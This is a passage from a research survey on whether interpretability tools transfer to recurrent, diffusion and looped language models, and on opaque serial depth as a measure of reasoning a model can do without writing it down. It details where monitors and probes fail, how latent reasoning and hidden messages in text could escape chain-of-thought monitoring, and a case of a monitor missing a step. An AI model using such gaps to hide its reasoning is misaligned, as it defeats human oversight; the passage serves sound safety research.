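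AI systems that do AI research could weaken lock-in sooner. The transformer is protected largely because nobody has done the same tedious work for its rivals, such as finding good settings at every scale or writing fast code for unusual operations. David Krueger suggested in *Big Picture AI Safety* that some designs fail only because they need too much fiddling from a human researcher, and that automating this would make them practical. AIs could also avoid much of the expense of switching by converting an existing model instead of training a new one, as Google did with DiffusionGemma.

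The simplest models of AI progress treat capability as the product of algorithmic quality and training computation, $C=A\cdot T$, so better algorithms help at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the possibility that the best algorithms outperform others only at large scale, as the transformer did. Automated researchers might then discover a much better architecture but have to wait for enough computing power to use it. That delay would give safety researchers time to study the design, provided the company developing it told them about it.

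But the same paper offers a second reading of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their budgets kept growing and they were looking for such algorithms. If computing power became scarce, people or AIs might look for designs that work well on small budgets, and then the wait could be short.

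## Whether tools for reading a model's internals transfer

Interpretability researchers kept their aims but had to replace most of their tools when they moved from image networks to language models. Moving from transformers to another kind of language model is a smaller step. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose made the first systematic test of whether tools transfer across that step in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They applied three methods developed on transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that developers can train in parallel.

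### Three methods on recurrent models

The test of steering covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues built the steering vector for layer $\ell$ from the average activations $h_\ell$ for the two answers:

$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid \neg z]$$

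Here $z$ means that the answer shows the behaviour. In Mamba 2.8B, adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ changed the probability of survival instinct by up to about 0.15, the largest change for any behaviour. In BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. These maxima are for different behaviours, so they show only that steering was roughly as strong in one model as in the other. Steering had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model.

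The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. A simpler method, the logit lens, rescales the activations at some layer and multiplies them by $W_U$, the matrix that normally turns the final activations into a score for each token. The tuned lens adds a correction, $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, which researchers train for each layer so that its prediction comes close to the final one:

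$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U,\qquad \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

On the recurrent models, as on transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer and improved with depth. But in Mamba's earliest layers the logit lens mostly returned the current input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. This sharing is unrelated to recurrence, but it affects how the lens's output should be interpreted.

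The third test came closest to a real safety problem. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could still find the right answer from the activations on hard questions with Bob. An overseer who can check only simple answers would face a similar problem.

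They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen false one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(h^{+})>s(h^{-})\big)$$

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, most of the probes scored above 0.70 on Mamba. The best used a difference of averages, like a steering vector, and scored 0.78, compared with 0.75 on BTLM. Two variants that learned without labelled answers scored 0.69 and 0.54. These scores are averages across subjects, and results varied widely between subjects. On Mamba, the best probe scored 0.98 for judging sentiment but only 0.52 for squaring numbers, although the model itself scored 0.77 at squaring when the prompt mentioned Alice. Probes on BTLM did about as badly at squaring, so Mamba's architecture was probably not the cause.

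All three methods work on the running total to which each layer adds its output, known as the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The three methods worked almost unchanged because none of them depends on what happens inside $F_\ell$, which includes attention in a transformer and a state-space update in Mamba.

The recurrent design also made a new method possible, which Paulo and colleagues call state steering. They computed the difference between average states of the model's fixed-size memory and added it to that memory. A single addition just before the reply was enough to change what followed, whereas ordinary steering alters the activations at every token. With a vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV replied in French to an English request for a story about dogs. Steering the memory and the activations together worked slightly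 better than either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two.

### Three costs of a shift

A shift can affect a method in three ways. The concept may fail because what the method measures no longer exists. The concept may hold, but researchers may have to rebuild the tool with new mathematics or a new procedure. Or the tool may work as it is, and researchers only have to retrain what it produces, such as a particular steering vector, probe or set of features.

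The methods that Paulo and colleagues tried on Mamba needed only retraining. Researchers already retrain such methods for most new transformers, because two models trained separately arrange their activations differently even if they have the same architecture. Rebuilding a method for a new architecture takes research, and may not be possible if the concept it relies on doesn't apply there.

### Methods that depend on attention

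Attention-head circuits are the clearest case of a concept failing. Researchers who study them look at which earlier tokens each head attends to, and a pure Mamba model has no such heads. However, Mamba's equations contain a partial substitute. Writing out the memory at each step in terms of all the earlier inputs gives

$$r_t=\sum_{i\le t} C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{i+1}\,B_i\,x_i$$

The factor in front of $x_i$ determines how much token $i$ contributes to the output at token $t$, so one can treat it as a hidden attention weight. Unlike real attention weights, these factors can be negative and don't sum to one.

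Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, compared explanations based on this idea with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the inputs, working backwards one layer at a time. The shares, called relevance, should add up to the same total at every layer, but three of Mamba's components change that total.

One of them is a gate that multiplies two quantities, both of which depend on the input. In a simplified version with $z_A=ax$ and $z_B=bx$, the output is $y=abx^2$. The usual calculation multiplies the input by the gradient, which gives

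$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx}=2abx^2=2y$$

so the relevance doubles each time it passes through a gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues corrected this by treating half of the gate's output as a constant. For the state-space update, they treated $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, and they made a similar repair to the activation function.

Each explanation was tested by altering words in order of their supposed relevance and measuring how much the prediction changed. A higher score means the explanation better identified the words the model used. On film reviews with a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the repaired method scored 1.157, compared with 0.820 for a version without the new rules and 0.452 for the better of two attention-based methods. In a separate comparison, leaving out only the rule for the state-space update cut the score from 1.978 to 0.577. The unrepaired method runs without errors and still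 highlights words, so a user might not notice how much worse it is.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also looked for circuits in Mamba, studying how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a standard test for transformers. Barez and colleagues list this study among several adaptations of interpretability tools to other architectures that have had "varying success".

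### Hybrids and recurrent memory

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. It needs only two comparable runs, and it works well on hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* used it on models that had to look up a word in a short list of pairs, such as "mango=wood". Each experiment used two prompts with the same list but different questions. The researchers took the output of one block of linear-attention layers at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it into the run on the second. Qwen3.5-9B then answered the first prompt's question in 97–99% of cases.

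Removing the same block, with prompts in the main format, left every answer correct because later layers compensated. A test that only removed the block and counted correct answers would therefore not have revealed its role. Searching the hybrid for a known transformer circuit wouldn't have found the block either, because it has no direct counterpart in an earlier account of how models retrieve information. The researchers also replaced blocks in Granite 4.0, a hybrid with a different kind of recurrent layer, with Qwen's. Accuracy recovered to 92–94% with no change to either model's weights. In larger Qwen models, however, a chain of blocks performs this role together, so a circuit found in a small hybrid may look different in a large one.

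Sparse autoencoders that read the residual stream only need retraining for a new architecture, as when Wang and colleagues compared Mamba with a transformer. Recurrent memory is harder to read because in many recent designs each token adds a matrix to the memory, while ordinary sparse autoencoders work with vectors. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) therefore built a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same shape as the model's updates, $k_t v_t^\top$. Each feature takes 256 numbers to store, whereas a feature for the flattened matrix would take 16,384 and might mix several updates together.

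Young tested the features by replacing one update to the memory with the best-matching feature. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the update did. A version adapted to Mamba-2 did so at 88.1% of positions. Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test, but the learned features also did better than random replacements.

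The same procedure failed on Qwen3.5-4B, where the features beat deletion only 48% of the time. Yet the autoencoder for this larger model reconstructed the memory more accurately than the smaller model's did, and reconstruction accuracy is the usual measure of quality. A team that checked only reconstruction would have concluded that the tool had scaled up successfully. Young also had a formula that accurately predicted how an edit to the memory would change the small Qwen model's output, but edits based on it had no effect on what Mamba-2 wrote.

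### Diffusion models

Sparse autoencoders need modest changes to work on a diffusion language model. Some words in the model's input are still masked, so researchers have to choose whether to train the autoencoder on activations at masked or unmasked positions. To steer the model, they also have to intervene at every refinement step and decide which positions to change.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B and compared the results with ordinary transformers. Its steering score rises when the intended concept is more present in the text and falls when the text is less fluent. At the deepest layer tested, Dream's best score was 0.38, while Qwen2.5's was −0.02. At one of the middle layers, Qwen2.5 did slightly better, with 0.14 against 0.11. Diffusion may make steering easier because it offers many chances to intervene, 30 in this experiment.

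A change of architecture may make monitoring harder. When Dream, a diffusion language model, filled in the words it was most confident about first, features in its deeper layers kept changing after it had chosen a word. A monitor that read the activations only when each word appeared could miss those later changes.

*DLM-Scope* also offers some evidence on whether these tools still work after a model is trained further. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions, except at the deepest layer, where steering had worked best.

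Circuits survived the conversion to diffusion less well. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two diffusion models together with the ordinary transformers their developers had converted. They used a method that estimates how much each connection inside a model contributes to an answer, and kept the 1,000 strongest connections. They measured the overlap between the two sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ as

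$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

For Qwen2.5 and Dream, the overlap was 0.29 on a task about comparing years, or about 450 shared connections out of 1,000. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result, it was 0.008, or about 16 shared connections. The average depth of the important connections also moved from around layer 16 to around layer 5. Kong and colleagues used only problems that both models had solved, so the difference wasn't simply due to one of them failing.

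This makes conversion less reassuring for safety researchers. Goel and colleagues had found that Dream's activations change from layer to layer much as Qwen's do, but similar activations evidently don't guarantee the same circuits. The method for finding circuits transferred to Dream, but the circuits it had found in Qwen would have been a poor guide to Dream's on the puzzle.

### Looped models

Looped models keep the residual stream and the attention heads. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) reports that in many such models, each layer and the behaviour of its attention heads settle into a stable state as the loops repeat. Each loop also tends to go through stages like those of an ordinary model. This suggests that researchers could still study attention heads in looped models.

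Reading the intermediate states has been harder. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied two lenses to Huginn, a small model that runs a four-layer core many times. The lenses systematically disagreed and showed little sign of a readable line of reasoning.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, had more success with a newer method. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the activations at point $v$ affects those at a later point $t$, averaged over many texts:

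$$J_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying the activations at $v$ by this matrix shows which words they make the model more likely to produce. Wang and Reid applied it to Huginn and to Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. They first had to treat Ouro as a model with 192 layers, because standard recording software otherwise keeps only the activations from the last loop, without warning.

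Each loop also needed its own lens. A single lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When the prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

The method for editing the model's reasoning also had to be rebuilt. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another partway through and checked whether the answer changed to match. In an ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did in 42% of trials. In Ouro, the rate was 38% when they made the edit in each of loops 2 to 4, but 21% when they edited only loop 2, because later loops recomputed the original concept. Deleting a single concept in loop 2 alone changed none of the answers. A developer who tried to suppress a dangerous concept this way might see it disappear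 at the edited layer and not realise that the next loop had restored it.

In Huginn, by contrast, edits worked only within about the last two of its 16 repetitions, and extending them to earlier repetitions added nothing. A single procedure is therefore unlikely to suit every looped model, and researchers would have to find out which procedure GLM-5.4 needs.

The rebuilding and retraining were both quick in this case. Wang and Reid published their work about two months after the Jacobian lens appeared. Fitting Ouro's lenses took a few hours, and on Huginn a lens fitted to one repetition was almost identical to one fitted to another. But both models had public weights, and outsiders could not do this work on a closed model.

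### What each method would cost

The table shows the highest cost that each method has incurred so far. A dash means that none of these studies tested the combination.

| Method | State-space models | Diffusion models | Looped models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Retrain the vectors | Rebuild, to act at every step | Rebuild, to act in the right loops |
| Probes for false answers | Retrain | – | – |
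| Tuned and Jacobian lenses | Retrain | – | Rebuild, with a lens for each loop |
| Sparse autoencoders | Retrain for the residual stream, rebuild for the memory | Rebuild the training procedure | – |
| Relevance propagation | Rebuild three rules | – | – |
| Attention-head circuits | Concept fails, except in a hybrid's attention layers | Map the circuits again | Concept seems to hold |

Most of the entries are about retraining or rebuilding, which supports Hua's expectation that much of this research will carry over. Steering vectors, which Hua was unsure about, have done better than that doubt suggested. The results also favour the modest version of the natural representation hypothesis, since methods that look for concepts have generally needed less work to transfer than those that follow a particular mechanism.

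Barez and colleagues are more cautious in their November 2026 survey. They say that recurrent models raise questions that earlier work on transformers did not address, including how to trace cause and effect through repeated updates to memory. They also say that a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models is still lacking. Their discussion of transfer beyond transformers doesn't cover looped models.

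The evidence also comes mostly from small models and simple tasks. Ouro and Huginn have 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters, and GLM-5.4 is more than 200 times the size of either. The failure in Young's study at 4 billion parameters shows that a tool can stop working after a much smaller increase in size. Looking up a word in a list is far easier to study than deception. None of these studies tested a deception monitor on a large model with a new architecture.

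The alternatives examined are all still close relatives of the transformer. They produce text, and their weights stay fixed after training. Nearly every method that transferred easily relied on the residual stream, so the concept behind several of them could fail at once in a design without one. Even if the architecture stayed the same, continual learning could change a model enough that a probe no longer fit it after a few days. Retraining, now the least demanding of the three kinds of work, would then have to continue for as long as the model kept learning, and overseers would need a way to detect when each probe was out of date.

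## How architecture limits the reasoning a model can do without writing it down

Reading a model's chain of thought avoids most of this retraining and rebuilding, but only while the model has to write out its hard reasoning. How much of that reasoning it must write out depends on the architecture.

### Why a transformer has to write

The obvious way to track five cups in a row through a long list of swaps is to update their order after every swap, which takes as many sequential steps as there are swaps. A transformer with 62 layers has only those layers in which to do this before it produces a token.

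*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations that the model stores for earlier tokens as "depth-frozen". If a 62-layer model has worked out the order after the first forty swaps by layer 50, it has only 12 layers left to use that result. It can use the result in all 62 layers only if it writes the order down.

A network can save time by combining swaps 1 and 2 while it combines 3 and 4, then merging the two results, so 1,024 swaps need only ten rounds. But theorists expect that, for any fixed number of layers, some lists will be too long for the network to process. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without a chain of thought. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a logic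 circuit of $T$ gates can solve.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested this on a family of problems that includes the cup puzzle. Small transformers trained to write out their steps solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Transformers trained without written steps got worse as the lists grew, until they did no better than a shallow circuit. According to the theory, replacing the steps with filler text doesn't help, so the model needs the content of the steps and not just the extra computing time.

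This is good evidence for tasks that are known to be serial. It is less clear whether the most dangerous things an AI could do are serial, though one standard form of planning probably is, under conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings. They expect models to use words roughly as people do because pretraining on human text teaches them to.

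### Counting the steps nobody can read

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs, since developers can put almost anything in a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a much smaller unit, the elementary operation. It defines opaque serial depth as the number of these operations on the longest path between two points that people can read.

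To calculate it, they treat the model as a circuit, a set of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each wire carries one number. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one. Every gate on a path counts as one step. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so eight numbers can be added in three steps, by adding four pairs, then two, then one. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

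Many different circuits compute the same function $f$, so the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\in C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and $P$ is any path through it. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Otherwise one could replace a very deep model with an enormous table of inputs and outputs, which would count as shallow.

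Finally, the calculation needs a list of readable points, which for an ordinary language model are the input and every token it writes. The result is the longest path anywhere in the model that runs from one readable point to another without passing through a third.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

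1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies an activation function (1 step), for a total of 2.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and applies the activation function (1 step), for a total of 4.
3. The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

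The depth is therefore at most $2+4+3=9$, although the network does 24 multiplications, because most of them happen at the same time.

They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, which has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, the bound is

$$11{,}322+20\cdot\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Fifty-two of the layers look only at nearby tokens, so their depth doesn't depend on $T$. The other ten read the whole text, and each adds up numbers across it twice, which is where the 20 comes from. At the maximum length of about 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662. Halving the text would reduce this by only 20. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, comes to 4,490, so 27 times the parameters gives only 2.6 times the depth.

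### How depth differs between architectures

The same method shows how depth grows in other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the number of activations per token and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | Longest unread path |
|---|---|---|
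| Transformer | $O(L(\log T+\log D))$ | One forward pass |
| Recurrent network | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | Up through the layers and along the whole text |
| Latent reasoning in continuous vectors | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D))$ | All the reasoning steps, one after another |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | Any number of earlier queries |

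Latent reasoning makes the largest difference within a single answer. If Gemma 3 27B reasoned for 1,000 steps in vectors that nobody could read, its depth would be about $1{,}000\times 11{,}662$, or 11.7 million operations in a row. If it wrote 1,000 ordinary tokens instead, it would do the same number of operations in a row, but a person could read what it had written after every 11,662.

Looping the layers a few times adds much less depth. If Gemma 3 27B ran all its layers twice for each token, its depth would be about 23,300, and if it ran them three times, about 34,900.

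But developers can increase the number of loops. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with two ordinary layers before a repeating core of four and two after it. With $r$ loops it has an effective depth of $2+4r+2$ layers, so 32 loops make its 8 real layers act like 132. The researchers varied $r$ at random during training, so anyone who runs the model can choose how many times it loops. School mathematics problems benefit from more loops than simpler questions do.

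In a basic looped model, the depth count starts again with each written token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that one memory-saving variant of Huginn removes that limit. Suppose a model loops eight times for each token but can store keys and values from only four loops, so the fifth loop overwrites the first. The next token's first loop then attends to results from the previous token's fifth. This carries information from a late stage to an early one without passing through text, and it can happen again at every token. The depth therefore grows with the length of the text, even if the text is filler.

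State-space models such as Mamba look as if they belong in the table's second row, because they carry a memory from token to token. They don't, because each update to the memory is linear. Two updates in a row combine into a single update of the same form:

$$h_2=A_2(A_1h_0+B_1x_1)+B_2x_2=(A_2A_1)\,h_0+(A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2)$$

A circuit can merge Mamba's updates in pairs, as it can when adding a list of numbers, and process 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. Opaque serial depth is based on the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Mamba's figure is only moderately higher than a transformer's, even when the software runs Mamba one token at a time. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that small changes to the design would let it do more serial computation. One of these changes, a nonlinear update, would make it much less clear how to train the model in parallel. Kimi K3's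 linear-attention layers add more depth than Mamba's, but still far less than one step per token.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a general rule that developers' need to train models on many tokens at once limits how much hidden step-by-step reasoning a design can allow. If the rule held, ordinary commercial pressure would keep models' reasoning fairly readable.

The full-bandwidth transformer is a serious counterexample. At each step it takes the activations from the top layer, which an ordinary transformer discards, and combines them with the token it just wrote to form the next input. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass. Wang and colleagues avoided the training problem by running the model over the whole text in parallel, shifting the top-layer activations one position to the right, and running it again. Three-quarters of the training batches used a single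 ordinary pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. In tests, the feedback remained stable through 1,000 passes.

Wang and colleagues' models had 1 billion parameters and matched or nearly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter reasoning. The researchers say that the feedback doesn't change how serial depth grows as a model writes, since producing $T$ tokens with $L$ layers takes $O(TL)$ steps with or without it. That is right for total depth, but the opaque part grows enormously, because information can now pass from the beginning of the output to the end without being written down. A person reading the output would still see normal sentences. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in a large model, but the need to train in parallel is evidently a weaker obstacle than it seemed.

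### How transparent DiffusionGemma is

DiffusionGemma seems at first to be another design that hides its reasoning. As it refines a block of text, it passes two things from one step to the next: the tokens now in the block, and a vector for each position. For a position where the model's scores for the possible tokens are $\ell$, the vector is

$$s=\text{softmax}(\ell)\,W_E$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is a 60–40 mixture of the two embeddings. The visible token would show only one of them.

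In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the opaque serial depth of DiffusionGemma and the corresponding Gemma 4 model. Gemma 4's depth is 21,235. If nobody can read what passes between DiffusionGemma's steps, its depth is 608,016 at its maximum of 48 steps, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. It usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the figure to about a third. If people can read everything that passes between steps, DiffusionGemma's depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

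To test how much of the vectors the model needed, the researchers kept only the most likely tokens in each mixture and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Whether they kept the top eight tokens or only those with a probability above 3%, the model scored as high as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, so on average it was not relying on fine detail in the vectors.

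They also checked what the remaining tokens were, using 800 prompts from real users. They counted a token as explained if it matched or closely resembled a word in the finished text, at the same position or up to ten positions away. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens passed, even in the earliest steps. This standard is generous, because commas or common words could pass it easily. Still, at most about 1,070 of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary could pass at any one position, so random tokens would nearly always have failed. Many tokens failed under the top-eight rule, especially in the later steps, when the model was almost certain of one token and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning there.

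DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 also did about equally well on the monitorability tests that OpenAI released in April. Some of these tests add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's text that the hint affected its answer. In others, the monitor looks for a theorem that any correct solution must use. DiffusionGemma wrote less than Gemma 4, which would normally make it harder to monitor, so the comparison may slightly understate its monitorability.

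This result has two important gaps. First, nobody separately tested reasoning within a single block, which might be harder to monitor. The answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma moves from block to block much as an ordinary model moves from token to token. Second, the only available test of catching bad behaviour was uninformative because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it.

Readable steps don't necessarily explain how the model got from one to the next. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to say how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, giving the answer first and the reasoning after. At step 4, its best guess was 9. It filled in the reasoning over the next three steps, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The finished text doesn't show that the answer changed. In code, the model often wrote the main loop before the variables that came earlier in the function.

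The most worrying example came from a number puzzle in which each term depended on earlier ones and the model had to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In one run, the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it. A monitor that saw only the finished text would have missed a digit the model needed for its reasoning. The model also sometimes held two versions of a sentence at once, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer. These versions differed mainly in spacing, and the researchers found no convincing case of the model holding two very different ideas this way.

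DiffusionGemma shows that a new architecture doesn't have to be less transparent, though this may be largely due to how Google built it, with vectors that are mixtures of word embeddings. Heavy reinforcement learning could teach a later model to use these vectors in less natural ways, and larger blocks would allow more reasoning within each block. Monitoring would also take more compute if the monitor had to read the likely tokens at every step.

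### Judging an architecture before training it

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. Their measure, natural-language-separated depth (NLS depth), doesn't treat a vector as readable just because researchers have decoded it. They think the work on decoding the model's vectors is worthwhile but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow.

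Under their definition, a path ends only at a point that meets these conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few with a meaning assigned by people, such as the end-of-text marker.
- The developer hasn't modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.
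- Training doesn't send gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through that point.

A company can check all of this from the model's design, training plan and intended use. It would list every route by which information gets from one forward pass to another, and identify the routes that avoid such points. Forward passes linked by a route that avoids them count as a single long computation. The company could do this before spending anything on training, when changing the design is still cheap.

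LLaDA and Dream have low depth because they pass only tokens between refinement steps. COCONUT, Meta's research design for latent reasoning, has high depth, as does any model that reasons in newly invented tokens with no human meaning. Memories stored as activations add depth, but notes written in text don't. A model also counts as deep if it repeatedly updates its weights while working on an answer, because the weights could carry hidden results. Ordinary training between tasks doesn't count. The third condition prevents a developer from making a model appear to reason in words by translating its activations into long passages of text and back.

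Sheffield and colleagues had to leave out most of what happens in later training to make NLS depth this predictable. A model's NLS depth would stay the same even if reinforcement learning turned its reasoning into gibberish, so they recommend reporting it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per token and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

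$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about $60\times(52+17+17)=5{,}160$. Doubling the number of activations adds only 240, but doubling the layers doubles the depth.

Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models larger in other ways. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have in the past, depth would grow by a factor of about $5^{1/8}\approx1.22$ a year and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double it at once. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000,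 while 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would give even a small model an NLS depth in the millions.

### How far to trust the number

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so all these figures are upper bounds. They also depend on how depth is calculated. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 5,728, which is 28% more than the hand count. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the same model because they allow more powerful gates and pack two 16-bit numbers onto one 32-bit wire. A single figure therefore means little without another model's depth calculated in the same way, so Redwood Research suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's.

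Even comparisons made with the same tool can mislead. The automatic calculator gives the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 a depth of 21,235 and the 31-billion-parameter version only 13,750. The smaller model uses mixture-of-experts layers, and its software sorts tokens by expert to save time, then restores their order. The calculator counts this sorting, although it contributes nothing to the model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used the calculator to argue that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth. Their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the example had 28 layers instead of 48 and a much shorter text. With 28 layers, Gemma's depth would have been about 6,600, so the difference in layers explains most of the gap.

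NLS depth has similar problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier because each of its 61 layers twice runs a 100-step procedure for rescaling 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 to the depth. The procedure has no learned parameters and clearly can't be used to hide a plan, and Sheffield and colleagues accept that counting its steps is a flaw in their definition.

The choice of readable points matters much more than any of this. For DiffusionGemma, the figure is either 1.1 or 28.6 depending on that choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about a model's reasoning from what appears at a given point. Another test is to paraphrase the text there and see whether the model performs worse. If it does, it may have been relying on something in the wording that people don't see, although paraphrasing can also hurt performance for unrelated reasons. Both tests need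 a trained model, so they can't replace a rule like Redwood's at the design stage.

Depth also measures what a model could do, which may be very different from what it does. DiffusionGemma could have done a lot of hidden reasoning, but it seems to have used that capacity mostly to guess its own next words. Better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning, and depth doesn't measure those gains. Real models fall well short of the theoretical limit. Twenty rounds of pairing would be enough for a million cup swaps, and many models have far more than twenty layers, yet the open reasoning models in *Ceiling of a Task* dropped to the baseline without their chain of thought.

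A low figure doesn't rule out every form of concealment. A transformer can in theory hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and a shallow model might learn to do this from a deeper model's outputs. Redwood had already called depth an incomplete guide for agents that exchange activations. For these agents, Sheffield and colleagues propose a separate measure, the total computation done by any group of AIs linked by signals that people can't read.

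How much reasoning a looped model can do without writing it down also depends on how many loops it is allowed to run. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure, but they also want to know the greatest depth at which the model still works well, since a company might later allow more loops. Anyone can investigate both for Huginn, because its weights and code are public. For Astra, outsiders rely on OpenAI's statement that the depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

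## GPT-6 Astra: a change of architecture at a leading laboratory

OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth was a reply to a press report. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that the forthcoming model used recurrent depth. Its source, an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, said that the technique improved the model's performance but meant that it would show less of its thinking. According to the article, this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

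Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered about four hours later. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models set off by "confused reporting". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) noted that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. But Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited their use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming the story.

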